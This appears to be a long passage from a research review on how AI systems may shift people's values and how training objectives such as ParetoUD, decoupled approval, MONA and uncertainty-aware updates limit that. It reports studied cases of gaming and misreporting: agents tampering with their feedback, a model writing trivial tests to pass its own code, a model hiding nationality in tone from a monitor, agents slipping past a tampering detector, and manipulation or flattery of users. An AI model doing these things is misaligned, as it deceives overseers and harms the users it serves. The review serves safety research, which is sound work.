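The initial objective, Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), scores every step with the reward function Bob had at the start. If he starts as natural Bob, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, its best policy is to keep him that way. If he later stopped being one by chance, the AI would try to convert him back over his objections. The researchers call this reward lock-in, after "value lock-in", other writers' term for the risk that advanced AI freezes a whole society's values. Relearning Bob's values from time to time might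 not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

Lock-in can also stop people from discovering what they like. In another of the paper's thought experiments, a person and a robot play a cooking game, and doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. At first the person cares about the team's score and about delivering finished dishes, but not about putting onions in pots. Putting in a single onion would make the person care about that task as much as delivering dishes. A robot that maximises the person's initial reward function has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when using one would raise the score.

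### The reluctant poet

The initial objective can give the AI a reason to change people, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

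An AI that scores everything by Derek's initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, which turns the ambitious Derek whose values it is serving into an unhappy one who scores each further step at −10. This change in his values is an unintended side effect of giving him what he wanted. The same thing can happen with any fixed target, and different numbers can make the person's later self arbitrarily unhappy. Everitt and colleagues' remedy, in which an AI plans as though its current reward function were permanent, has the same weakness.

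### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob when he starts in his natural state and for Derek when he starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
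| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
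| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their values develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The first six objectives can all permit harmful influence. The natural shifts objective avoids locking people into their initial values, but Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so this objective also pushes him into poetry. The myopic objective ignores later steps, which removes some, but not all, of the reasons to influence people. The privileged objective works only if the designers choose the right version of a person, and choosing ambitious Derek leads to the same unhappy result.

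The constrained objective goes to the other extreme by ruling out any change to how a person's values would otherwise have developed, even a change for the better brought about by a therapist or teacher.

Existing training methods loosely resemble several of these objectives. In RLHF, an annotator judges a reply after reading it, so the judgement includes any effect the reply had on the annotator. This resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, or the myopic objective if the whole reply counts as one step. The comparison is more useful for spotting possible incentives than for predicting what a particular model will do.

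### Giving every self a veto

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence without first defining it. It starts from a condition they call unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets this condition if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π when R_θ scores every step, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Every self the person could become must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

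For Bob, this leaves only inaction. Natural Bob scores ten steps of inaction at 100 in total. Showing him conspiracy theories once would reduce the total to 90 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes it. Influenced Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000 and would prefer almost anything else, but he can't override the veto.

The condition is less restrictive when a person's selves agree on something. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage either career and rules out doing nothing. Inaction always passes the first condition, but it fails the second if some other policy is better for every self. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, are therefore not quite right that inaction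 always satisfies ParetoUD. Their broader complaint, that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice, is fair, because a person has many possible selves and any one of them can block a policy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards one of them. Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards judge themselves better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every self that could result from them.

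Pettigrew has also suggested that people facing such decisions should take a weighted average of what their different selves want. This would avoid the vetoes, but the result depends on the weights, and the example gives no basis for choosing them. If the AI scored every step by a fixed average of the two Bobs, it would leave Bob alone only if natural Bob had more than about 65% of the weight.

### A target or a baseline?

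Learning can still be uninfluenceable when people's values change, because Armstrong and colleagues' condition concerns what the AI learns. The AI can't change the values Bob had on the first day or the values he would have developed without it. The initial and natural shifts objectives each use one of these as the target, so an AI could learn its target without being able to steer it.

In Derek's case, the AI can learn exactly what he wants, without influencing the answer, and still make him miserable by pursuing it, because he will not always want it.

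Carroll and colleagues also prove that a fixed target exists once someone has chosen an objective, so the difficulty is in choosing one. Any DR-MDP with a chosen objective can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function, provided the state includes the full history.

Their best argument that mathematics alone can't settle this choice is a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would be at least tempted to let it nudge Diana. Yet the two cases have the same states, actions and rewards, so any rule based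 only on these must treat them alike.

One could object that the model leaves out the difference that matters, which is that Bob has acquired false beliefs while Diana has exercised. The researchers accept that a fuller description could distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could anticipate and measure everything relevant in an open-ended setting such as social media.

They also doubt that a person has one "true reward function" underlying all these changes, though they argue mainly that nobody could find it. To find it, a learning method would have to correct for every bias in the person's feedback, or the person would have to give feedback in an ideal state, fully informed and calm. That difficulty is a good reason not to rely on such a function, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The examples prove only that each objective can fail and don't show how often it would.

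The evidence therefore suggests that designers can fix a target, but that they have to choose it, and that their choice will favour some of a person's values over others. This is a weaker claim than that no fixed target exists. Designers may even have to choose what counts as "doing nothing". Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that can show either news or clickbait. They treat showing news as inaction because they expect that a simple system based on users' votes would show news, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A recommender has to show something, and which policies count as improvements depends on which option is treated as inaction.

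### Deciding which changes are acceptable

Kanwal and Tran accept that designers must choose a baseline and propose limiting how far an AI may move people from it. The baseline, π₀, need not be inaction. For an educational AI, it might be what a human tutor would do. At each time t, they measure the distance between the preferences people would be expected to have under the AI's policy π and under the baseline:

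Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The AI must keep this distance within one limit at each step and keep the total over time within a second limit. The total matters because some changes last longer than others. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's value priorities shifted while they talked to a chatbot but had largely recovered by the next task. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts that persisted for 14 days.

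This is more flexible than a veto, but the formula compares averages, so an AI that had a 5% chance of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would move his expected preferences only slightly. An AI equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions might not move the average at all. Kanwal and Tran describe their formulas as a starting point and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

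Another of their conditions distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's more clearly. It requires that an AI not increase, on average, the factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would rule out feeding Bob conspiracy theories but allow a nudge to exercise. The condition fits the idea of judging influence by a person's own informed standards, and it suggests that Bob, the paper's most prominent example, is one of the easier cases. Derek's case is harder because he already knows that poetry may not make him happy, so correcting his beliefs would not settle whether to encourage him.

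*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers this problem for an AI adviser that helps people live by their own values. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold people to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever they say they value now. These options are close to the initial and real-time objectives, and Lang rejects both as general rules. Suppose the adviser has learned that someone wants to be a vegetarian, but when a generous host offers them meat, they say they don't value being vegetarian. The adviser may have misunderstood them from the start, or they may have changed their mind. They may also be giving in to temptation and disowning a value they still hold, which can sound just like a change of mind.

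Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the person give each other reasons. The more sudden and unexplained a change is, the more the adviser asks the person to justify it before updating its understanding of their values. The adviser doesn't overrule the person's decisions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that the right response to a changed judgement depends on its cause. The AI should adjust its aims in response to a considered change but not to random variation.

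Co-reasoning is a sensible way to treat people, but a conversation about whether someone's values have changed can itself change them. An AI rewarded by the person's approval also has an incentive to accept whichever answer they would like to hear. Co-reasoning also favours people who can explain themselves. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser that asked Huck to justify abandoning his principles might have talked him out of helping Jim.

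*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines transcripts of real conversations to separate cases in which an AI distorted a user's values from cases in which the user genuinely refined them. Its instructions count a case as distortion only if there is explicit evidence that the AI caused the change or that the user regrets it, such as a user who later describes feeling "talked into" a moral position. This rule avoids blaming the AI for every change of mind, but it can only find people who noticed what happened to them and minded. It would miss influenced Bob, who is happy with his conspiracy theories.

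## The case for limiting what the AI optimises

Even if designers cannot settle which of a person's changing values an AI should serve, they might still ensure that the AI is not rewarded for changing those values. The usual method is to credit each action only with the feedback people give on that action. If flattering a user today leads the user to give higher ratings tomorrow, those ratings are not credited to the flattery.

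### Feedback as a judgement of the latest action

Researchers first used this kind of training to let people who can't program teach robots and game-playing software. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person signals approval or disapproval while watching a program play Tetris, for example. TAMER uses these signals to fit a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the person's feedback on action a in situation s. The program then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. People need a moment to react, so in fast tasks the method spreads each signal over the last few actions.

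Most reinforcement learning agents instead maximise a discounted sum of future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, which makes it fully myopic. Knox and Stone argue that it loses little by this, because an attentive trainer has already done the looking ahead. A trainer who sees the program leave a gap that will cause trouble ten pieces later can disapprove straight away. The feedback is then a direct label on the action, and there is no need to add up the feedback that comes later.

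### Loops of praise

Knox and Stone went on to show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that adding up later feedback can also do harm. People praise more than they criticise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism.

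Suppose a robot has to walk to a goal, and the task ends when it arrives. If walking in a circle earns slightly more praise than criticism, the robot can keep circling and collecting reward forever. With γ = 1 the total reward is infinite, so it exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A smaller γ reduces the problem, because a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) in total, which is 50 when γ is 0.99 but less than 2 when γ is 0.7.

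They first tested this with 19 models of human feedback, fitted while people trained a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. They trained new agents on each model with different values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

The people whose feedback produced those models had been teaching myopic agents, and they might have taught far-sighted ones differently. So in a second experiment, 42 people each taught a robot to cross a 30-cell maze, and each robot's γ stayed fixed throughout. Success fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop with net positive reward. Some people tried to adapt, and one reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key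 worked.

These agents exploited a habit of giving praise without changing anyone's opinion, so this is a case of reward hacking. But it shows how an AI can maximise total approval while failing at the task people want done. A chatbot that maximised a user's total approval over a conversation might likewise get more approval by prolonging the conversation than by solving the user's problem.

Changing the task can also make far-sighted robots trainable. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start and let it keep earning reward. Finishing no longer cut off the praise, and robots with γ = 0.99 learned the task well. There was also evidence that these robots learned where the goal was, not just a series of moves. Such a robot can find another route if someone blocks the usual one, whereas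 a myopic robot needs its trainer to judge every move. But the excess of praise caused trouble again when the robots updated their estimates mainly for nearby cells, as many practical algorithms do.

### When an action corrupts its own score

Myopia also fails if a single action can raise the feedback it receives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way around this. Its motivating example, much like Alice's case, is a personal assistant that may learn to make its user easier to satisfy.

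In their model, a person gives an approval score, δ(s, k), to a possible action k in situation s. This score is meant to take the action's later consequences into account. Meanwhile the AI carries out an action a, which leads to a new situation s′, where something may have inflated the feedback by an amount c_s′. The AI therefore receives

d = δ(s, k) + c_s′

In ordinary training k and a are the same action, so an action that inflates feedback also gets the inflated score. In decoupled approval, the AI draws both from its current policy π but draws them independently, as if rolling the same die twice. It carries out a, asks the person about k, and then updates the policy's parameters θ:

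θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the size of the update, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. The feedback changes the probability of the action the AI asked about, without crediting the action it took.

Suppose an assistant can either help its user, which the user scores at 1, or press a button, which the user scores at 0 but which adds 10 to the next score. The assistant starts out choosing each half the time. In ordinary training, helping earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the assistant learns to press. With decoupling, the button has been pressed half the time whichever action the assistant asks about, so helping averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and pressing averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Pressing the button adds 5 to both averages, so the true difference of 1 remains.

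The general proof works the same way. The inflation depends on a, and a is independent of k, so the inflation's average contribution to the update is the average of c_s′ multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero because probabilities sum to 1, so a policy can't make every action more likely at once. The expected update is therefore the same as with honest feedback. The inflation still adds noise to learning, because a score of 10 or 11 moves the policy much more in a single update than a score of 1 does.

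Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world. An agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could open a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The distance between two blocks in the room encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its own score by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

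| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopia alone prevented most of the tampering. The myopic agents did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across one on the way to an apple. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The detector did worse than either, because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

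These results are averages of only two training runs per method. The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people. The method assumes that approval is accurate, and this set-up ensured that it was.

The proof also assumes that inflation raises the score of every possible query by the same amount. A compliment might do this if it improves the user's mood and the mood lifts all ratings equally. But if a chatbot convinces the user that a useless supplement works, the user will approve more of recommending the supplement and of little else. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and accept that their guarantee does not cover them, although they suspect that decoupling may still help when such actions are rare.

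This is a serious gap for chatbots, because a person can't judge a reply without reading it, and reading a persuasive reply can sway them. Asking about a reply that the chatbot never sent as its answer would not help, because the person would still have to read it. Decoupling suits cases in which the AI influences people through its actions in the world and asking for feedback is itself harmless.

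### What a short horizon removes and what it hides

The effect of a short horizon depends on the kind of influence, as the agents that tampered only with blocks in their path illustrate. The horizon is the number of steps over which the AI adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues analyse its effect with their dynamic-reward model, in which an AI's actions can change how a person scores things, and find that the horizon matters in three ways.

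Limiting what the AI optimises limits what it can learn to do. For example, if changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an AI trained to optimise over only five steps cannot learn to do it.

It also affects whether influence pays. Influence can cost reward at first, as it did with Bob, whose conversion paid only over three steps or more. The paper's theorem about long horizons makes this precise for a simple class of cases. The person starts with one reward function, some action can switch them permanently to another, and nothing happens by chance. The AI maximises the real-time objective. Write r̄ for the average reward per step in the very long run. If

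r̄(after the switch) − r̄(best policy that never causes the switch) > ε

where ε is some positive margin, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy influences the person. The initial cost is paid once, while the gain grows with every step. Influence that costs 1,000 points and then gains 1 point per step has paid for itself after 1,000 steps. So even a slight advantage in having more easily pleased users becomes a reason to create them, if the AI plans far enough ahead. The theorem does not show that such an advantage exists for any real product.

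The third effect works in the opposite direction, because some influence seems worthwhile only if the AI ignores its later effects. In the paper's example, a recommender system can show clickbait, which earns more reward immediately but leaves users disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user gives a reward of 3 for clickbait and 2 for a good video, while a disillusioned user gives 1 for clickbait and 0 for a good video. A myopic system picks clickbait every time and earns 3 + 9 = 12 over ten steps, whereas showing only good videos would earn 20. A system that planned all ten steps would show clickbait only at the last one. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

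Shortening the horizon therefore removes some influence, makes some of it unrewarding, and excludes the later harm of the rest from what the system optimises. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. The clickbait case does suggest a remedy. If the reward for each recommendation already included the damage to the user's trust, a myopic system would avoid clickbait.

### Foresight from an overseer

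*MONA*, from Google DeepMind, builds a training method on this idea. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, predicts how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, and this prediction becomes part of the action's reward. The agent then picks the action a that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns each step because the overseer expected the step to help. It gets no credit for what happens later. In Everitt and colleagues' kind of causal diagram, the chains of arrows from an action to its rewards stop at the current step.

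The method targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a reward that a later one collects. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick. If they haven't thought of it, an action that only makes sense as preparation for it won't look useful to them, so they won't approve it.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

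In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on a separate set of proper tests. Under MONA, passing the tests did not reinforce the earlier choice of easy ones. The model earned less measured reward but did better on the proper tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected training in subtle ways.

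In the second setting, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant, whose loan it should accept, as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed the nationality to English and nothing else, the model warned of "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

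The experiment is better evidence that rewarding outcomes can produce hidden signals than that monitoring teaches a model to hide what it is doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole. An agent that blocks the camera's view can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original study's released data to confirm that the ordinary and MONA agents behaved differently. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%.

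### Where good approval comes from

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a formula with the intended behaviour built in. Real overseers have to judge for themselves, and how they do so matters a great deal.

Letting overseers check results can undo the method. In another version of the loan task, each summary's approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that leaked nationality led to better decisions and so to higher approval. In the extreme case, an overseer who scored each step by the task's final result would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. *MONA* therefore requires approval to depend on what the overseer predicts, not on what happens.

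This rules out some of the most informative feedback people can give. Someone who has followed a chatbot's advice for a month knows more about its quality than someone who has just read it. Another research group proposed to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated outcome of an answer before they judged it. *MONA* argues that this could bring back multi-step hacking, and favours giving overseers better help in judging answers. Using outcomes to reduce sycophancy conflicts with withholding them to prevent multi-step hacking, so a developer worried about both problems would have to decide which is worse.

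Heath also tried replacing the perfect approval formula with one learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action led to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it led to cheating, and Heath used the first estimate minus the second as approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and most configurations had only one run. Still, the result shows that MONA's good behaviour in this test depended on very good approval, and Heath concludes that building such approval is now the main engineering problem.

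Lengthening the horizon can make up for poor approval. When *MONA* added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to finish the task, and planning further ahead also made cheating more likely. Some horizons still gave good performance without cheating, even with a lot of noise. But a developer would have to find those horizons without being able to see the cheating, because MONA is meant for cheating that developers can't detect.

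### The cost in capability

An agent that only learns steps its overseer considers promising will miss good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA*'s example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. Go has an exact rule for who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the reward only approximates what people want, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer often can't tell which.

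MONA's loss of performance is limited. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total reward an expert could be expected to get from the situation it leads to. At every step, the agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. It therefore provably does at least as well as the expert from any starting point, and it can do better. This means MONA can go beyond imitating people, even if it would rarely find a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

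In early 2025, the paper advised against using MONA on existing systems, because developers could still catch and correct reward hacking as it appeared. It presented the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow. Using MONA on those systems would mean giving up measurable performance for safety benefits that developers mostly can't measure, which is hard to justify to anyone who sees only the measurements.

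### One reply can be enough

None of these methods removes the reward for an answer that wins approval by misleading the person who judges it. *MONA* acknowledges that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe its current action will turn out well, and names sycophancy as a problem it cannot solve. A chatbot that tells users what they already believe doesn't need to plan ahead, because it gets their approval immediately.

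A language model can do a lot in a single step. If the step is a whole reply, the model can build trust in the first paragraph and use it in the third without optimising beyond that step. *MONA* recommends keeping each step small enough that overseers can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm. A shorter step is easier to check for false statements, but it may not be easier to check for flattery, which can fit in a sentence.

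Much RLHF is already close to myopic, so shortening the horizon would change little there. The case for limiting what the AI optimises is stronger for agents that take many actions before anyone judges the result, and for products that train on a user's reactions over weeks. Even in these cases, it matters who gives the approval. A user's click on a headline is immediate feedback that involves no foresight, so a myopic system trained on clicks would still recommend clickbait. MONA's approval would have to come from someone who can predict how the recommendations will affect the user, and who isn't the person being influenced.

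## The case for conservative, uncertainty-aware value updates

Shortening an AI's horizon does not remove every reward for misleading people, because a single misleading reply can win approval. Developers could instead change what the AI concludes when someone approves. The strongest version of the argument for this has three steps. An AI should treat feedback as evidence about what its trainer values, because people sometimes approve of things they would reject if they knew more. It should discount feedback that its own behaviour may have produced, just as you would discount a scale's reading if you were leaning on it. While it remains unsure what the trainer values, it should act cautiously, because a wrong guess may do harm that is hard to undo.

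### Approval as evidence

An AI that treats approval as the definition of success gains as much from a deceived user's thumbs up as from a satisfied user's. It has less reason to seek approval through deception if it treats approval only as evidence of what the user values, because a deceived user's thumbs up provides very little of that evidence.

An agent that treats feedback as evidence can still manipulate it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows this with a chess-playing agent that uses its reward signal to learn which of two reward functions is the true one. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a function that scores a loss at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. But the agent can tamper with its reward sensor. If it loses on purpose and sets the sensor to report 1, it will become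 certain that losing is good, since only the second function gives a loss a score of 1. The agent therefore chooses to lose, because it expects 1 from losing and 0 from a neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if the agent's prediction of what its sensor will report matches its prediction of what an accurate sensor would report, given its beliefs about the true reward function. If the agent loses and tampers with its sensor, the sensor is certain to report 1, but an accurate sensor would have only a 1/3 chance of doing so. The rule therefore excludes this plan. Without tampering, the agent values a loss at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3 and avoids losing. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change your belief that there is milk in it, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk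 in front of your eyes as you open the door.

This rule again applies conservation of expected evidence, here to beliefs about values. It is attractive because designers do not have to list every way of tampering. In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always distorted its sensor to get the highest reward. Under most settings, an agent constrained by the rule could choose only options with an undistorted sensor. But the proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for later work.

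The rule must also cover how beliefs about values depend on other facts. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), an AI thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to produce. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. Without further guidance, it will make three of the easier one, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks a reliable source who will say that the harder one is right, it will make one of that and get a reward of 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet its average belief in cake is 1/2 whether it asks or not. Armstrong therefore requires that no action shift the AI's expected beliefs about values, even once some other fact is given, such as which option is easier. An AI that meets this condition gains nothing by not asking, because it already takes the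 source's answer into account.

### Discounting approval the AI may have secured

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to reorganise a user's entire photo archive. It gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the plan is good, meaning that the user would want it if she understood what it involved. She approves of good plans with probability 0.8 and of bad ones with probability 0.2. If she approves and the assistant takes this at face value, Bayes' rule gives

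P(good | approval) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

But suppose the assistant described the plan so favorably that there was a 1/2 chance she would approve it whether or not it was good. She would then approve with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the plan is good and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is bad. After she approves, the assistant should raise its probability that the plan is good only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If she was certain to approve either way, the assistant has learned nothing and should stay at 0.5.

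These differences can change what the AI does. Suppose plan A, reorganising the archive, is worth 10 if the hypothesis is right and −20 if it is wrong, while plan B, sorting only the newest photos, is worth 3 either way.

| What the assistant assumes about the approval | Belief that plan A is good | Expected value of plan A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had no influence on it | 0.8 | 4 | A |
| There is a 1/2 chance that it secured it regardless | 0.6 | −2 | B |
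| It certainly secured it | 0.5 | −5 | B |

An assistant that correctly accounts for its influence on the user cannot expect steering to change its beliefs on average. Suppose its belief starts at 0.5. If it gives the glowing description, the user approves with probability 0.75, which raises the belief to 0.6, and otherwise disapproves, which lowers it to 0.2. The average is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neutral question leads to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which also averages 0.5.

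Steering can even make the assistant worse off, because it destroys information. If the assistant asks neutrally, it hears yes half the time and chooses plan A, worth 4, and otherwise hears no and chooses plan B, worth 3, for an average of 3.5. If it steers so that approval is certain, it learns nothing from the answer and settles for plan B, worth 3. The naive assistant foresees that securing approval will raise its belief to 0.8, so it expects 4 from steering and 3.5 from a neutral question. It therefore steers and chooses plan A, and gets −5 on average.

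The discount penalises only some kinds of influence. If the assistant explains the plan well, the user might approve of a good plan with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05. Her approval would then be stronger evidence that the plan is good, and the expected value of asking would rise from 3.5 to 5.75. As in the earlier distinction between teaching and manipulation, a good explanation makes approval depend more on the plan's merits, while a manipulative one makes it depend less.

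When the AI cannot tell how far someone has manipulated a person, it may be unable to learn from that person at all. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) proves this for an extreme case, where a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes and its choice does not depend on what they want. The AI can then learn nothing about their wishes from their behaviour.

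An AI can recover some information by consulting people it has not influenced. Ward proposes a "shared value prior", an assumption that different people want similar things. In the motivating example, two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines, and one assistant can poison the other assistant's user to stop them from giving feedback. An assistant that assumes shared values has a reason not to, because that person's honest feedback is also evidence about what its own user wants. If a second person, who never heard the glowing description, also approved of plan A, the photo assistant could move from 0.6 to about 0.86. But this works only to the extent that people want the same things, and they are more likely to agree about not being poisoned than about how to arrange photos. Ward also warns that the assumption could lead an AI to interrogate people for information.

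### When uncertainty makes deference worthwhile

An AI that is unsure what someone wants can also let them decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is in the AI's interest. A robot can take an action worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act immediately, which bypasses the person's control, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

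Write h(U) for the chance that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[h(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person is perfectly rational, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, so being switched off helps it when the action would have been a mistake.

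For Plan A, the incentive to wait shrinks as the AI becomes more certain. At a belief of 0.6, acting is worth −2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for a rational user is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the incentive to wait is 6. The incentive falls to 8 − 4 = 4 at a belief of 0.8, and to 9.9 − 9.7 = 0.2 at 0.99.

A small incentive to wait easily disappears if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the user decides wrongly one time in ten. At a belief of 0.8, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still more than acting is worth. At 0.99, waiting is worth about 8.9 and acting is worth 9.7, so the assistant goes ahead without her, which is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

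They derive an exact condition for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ². The robot should wait if and only if

σ² · E[h′(U)] > |m| · P(correction)

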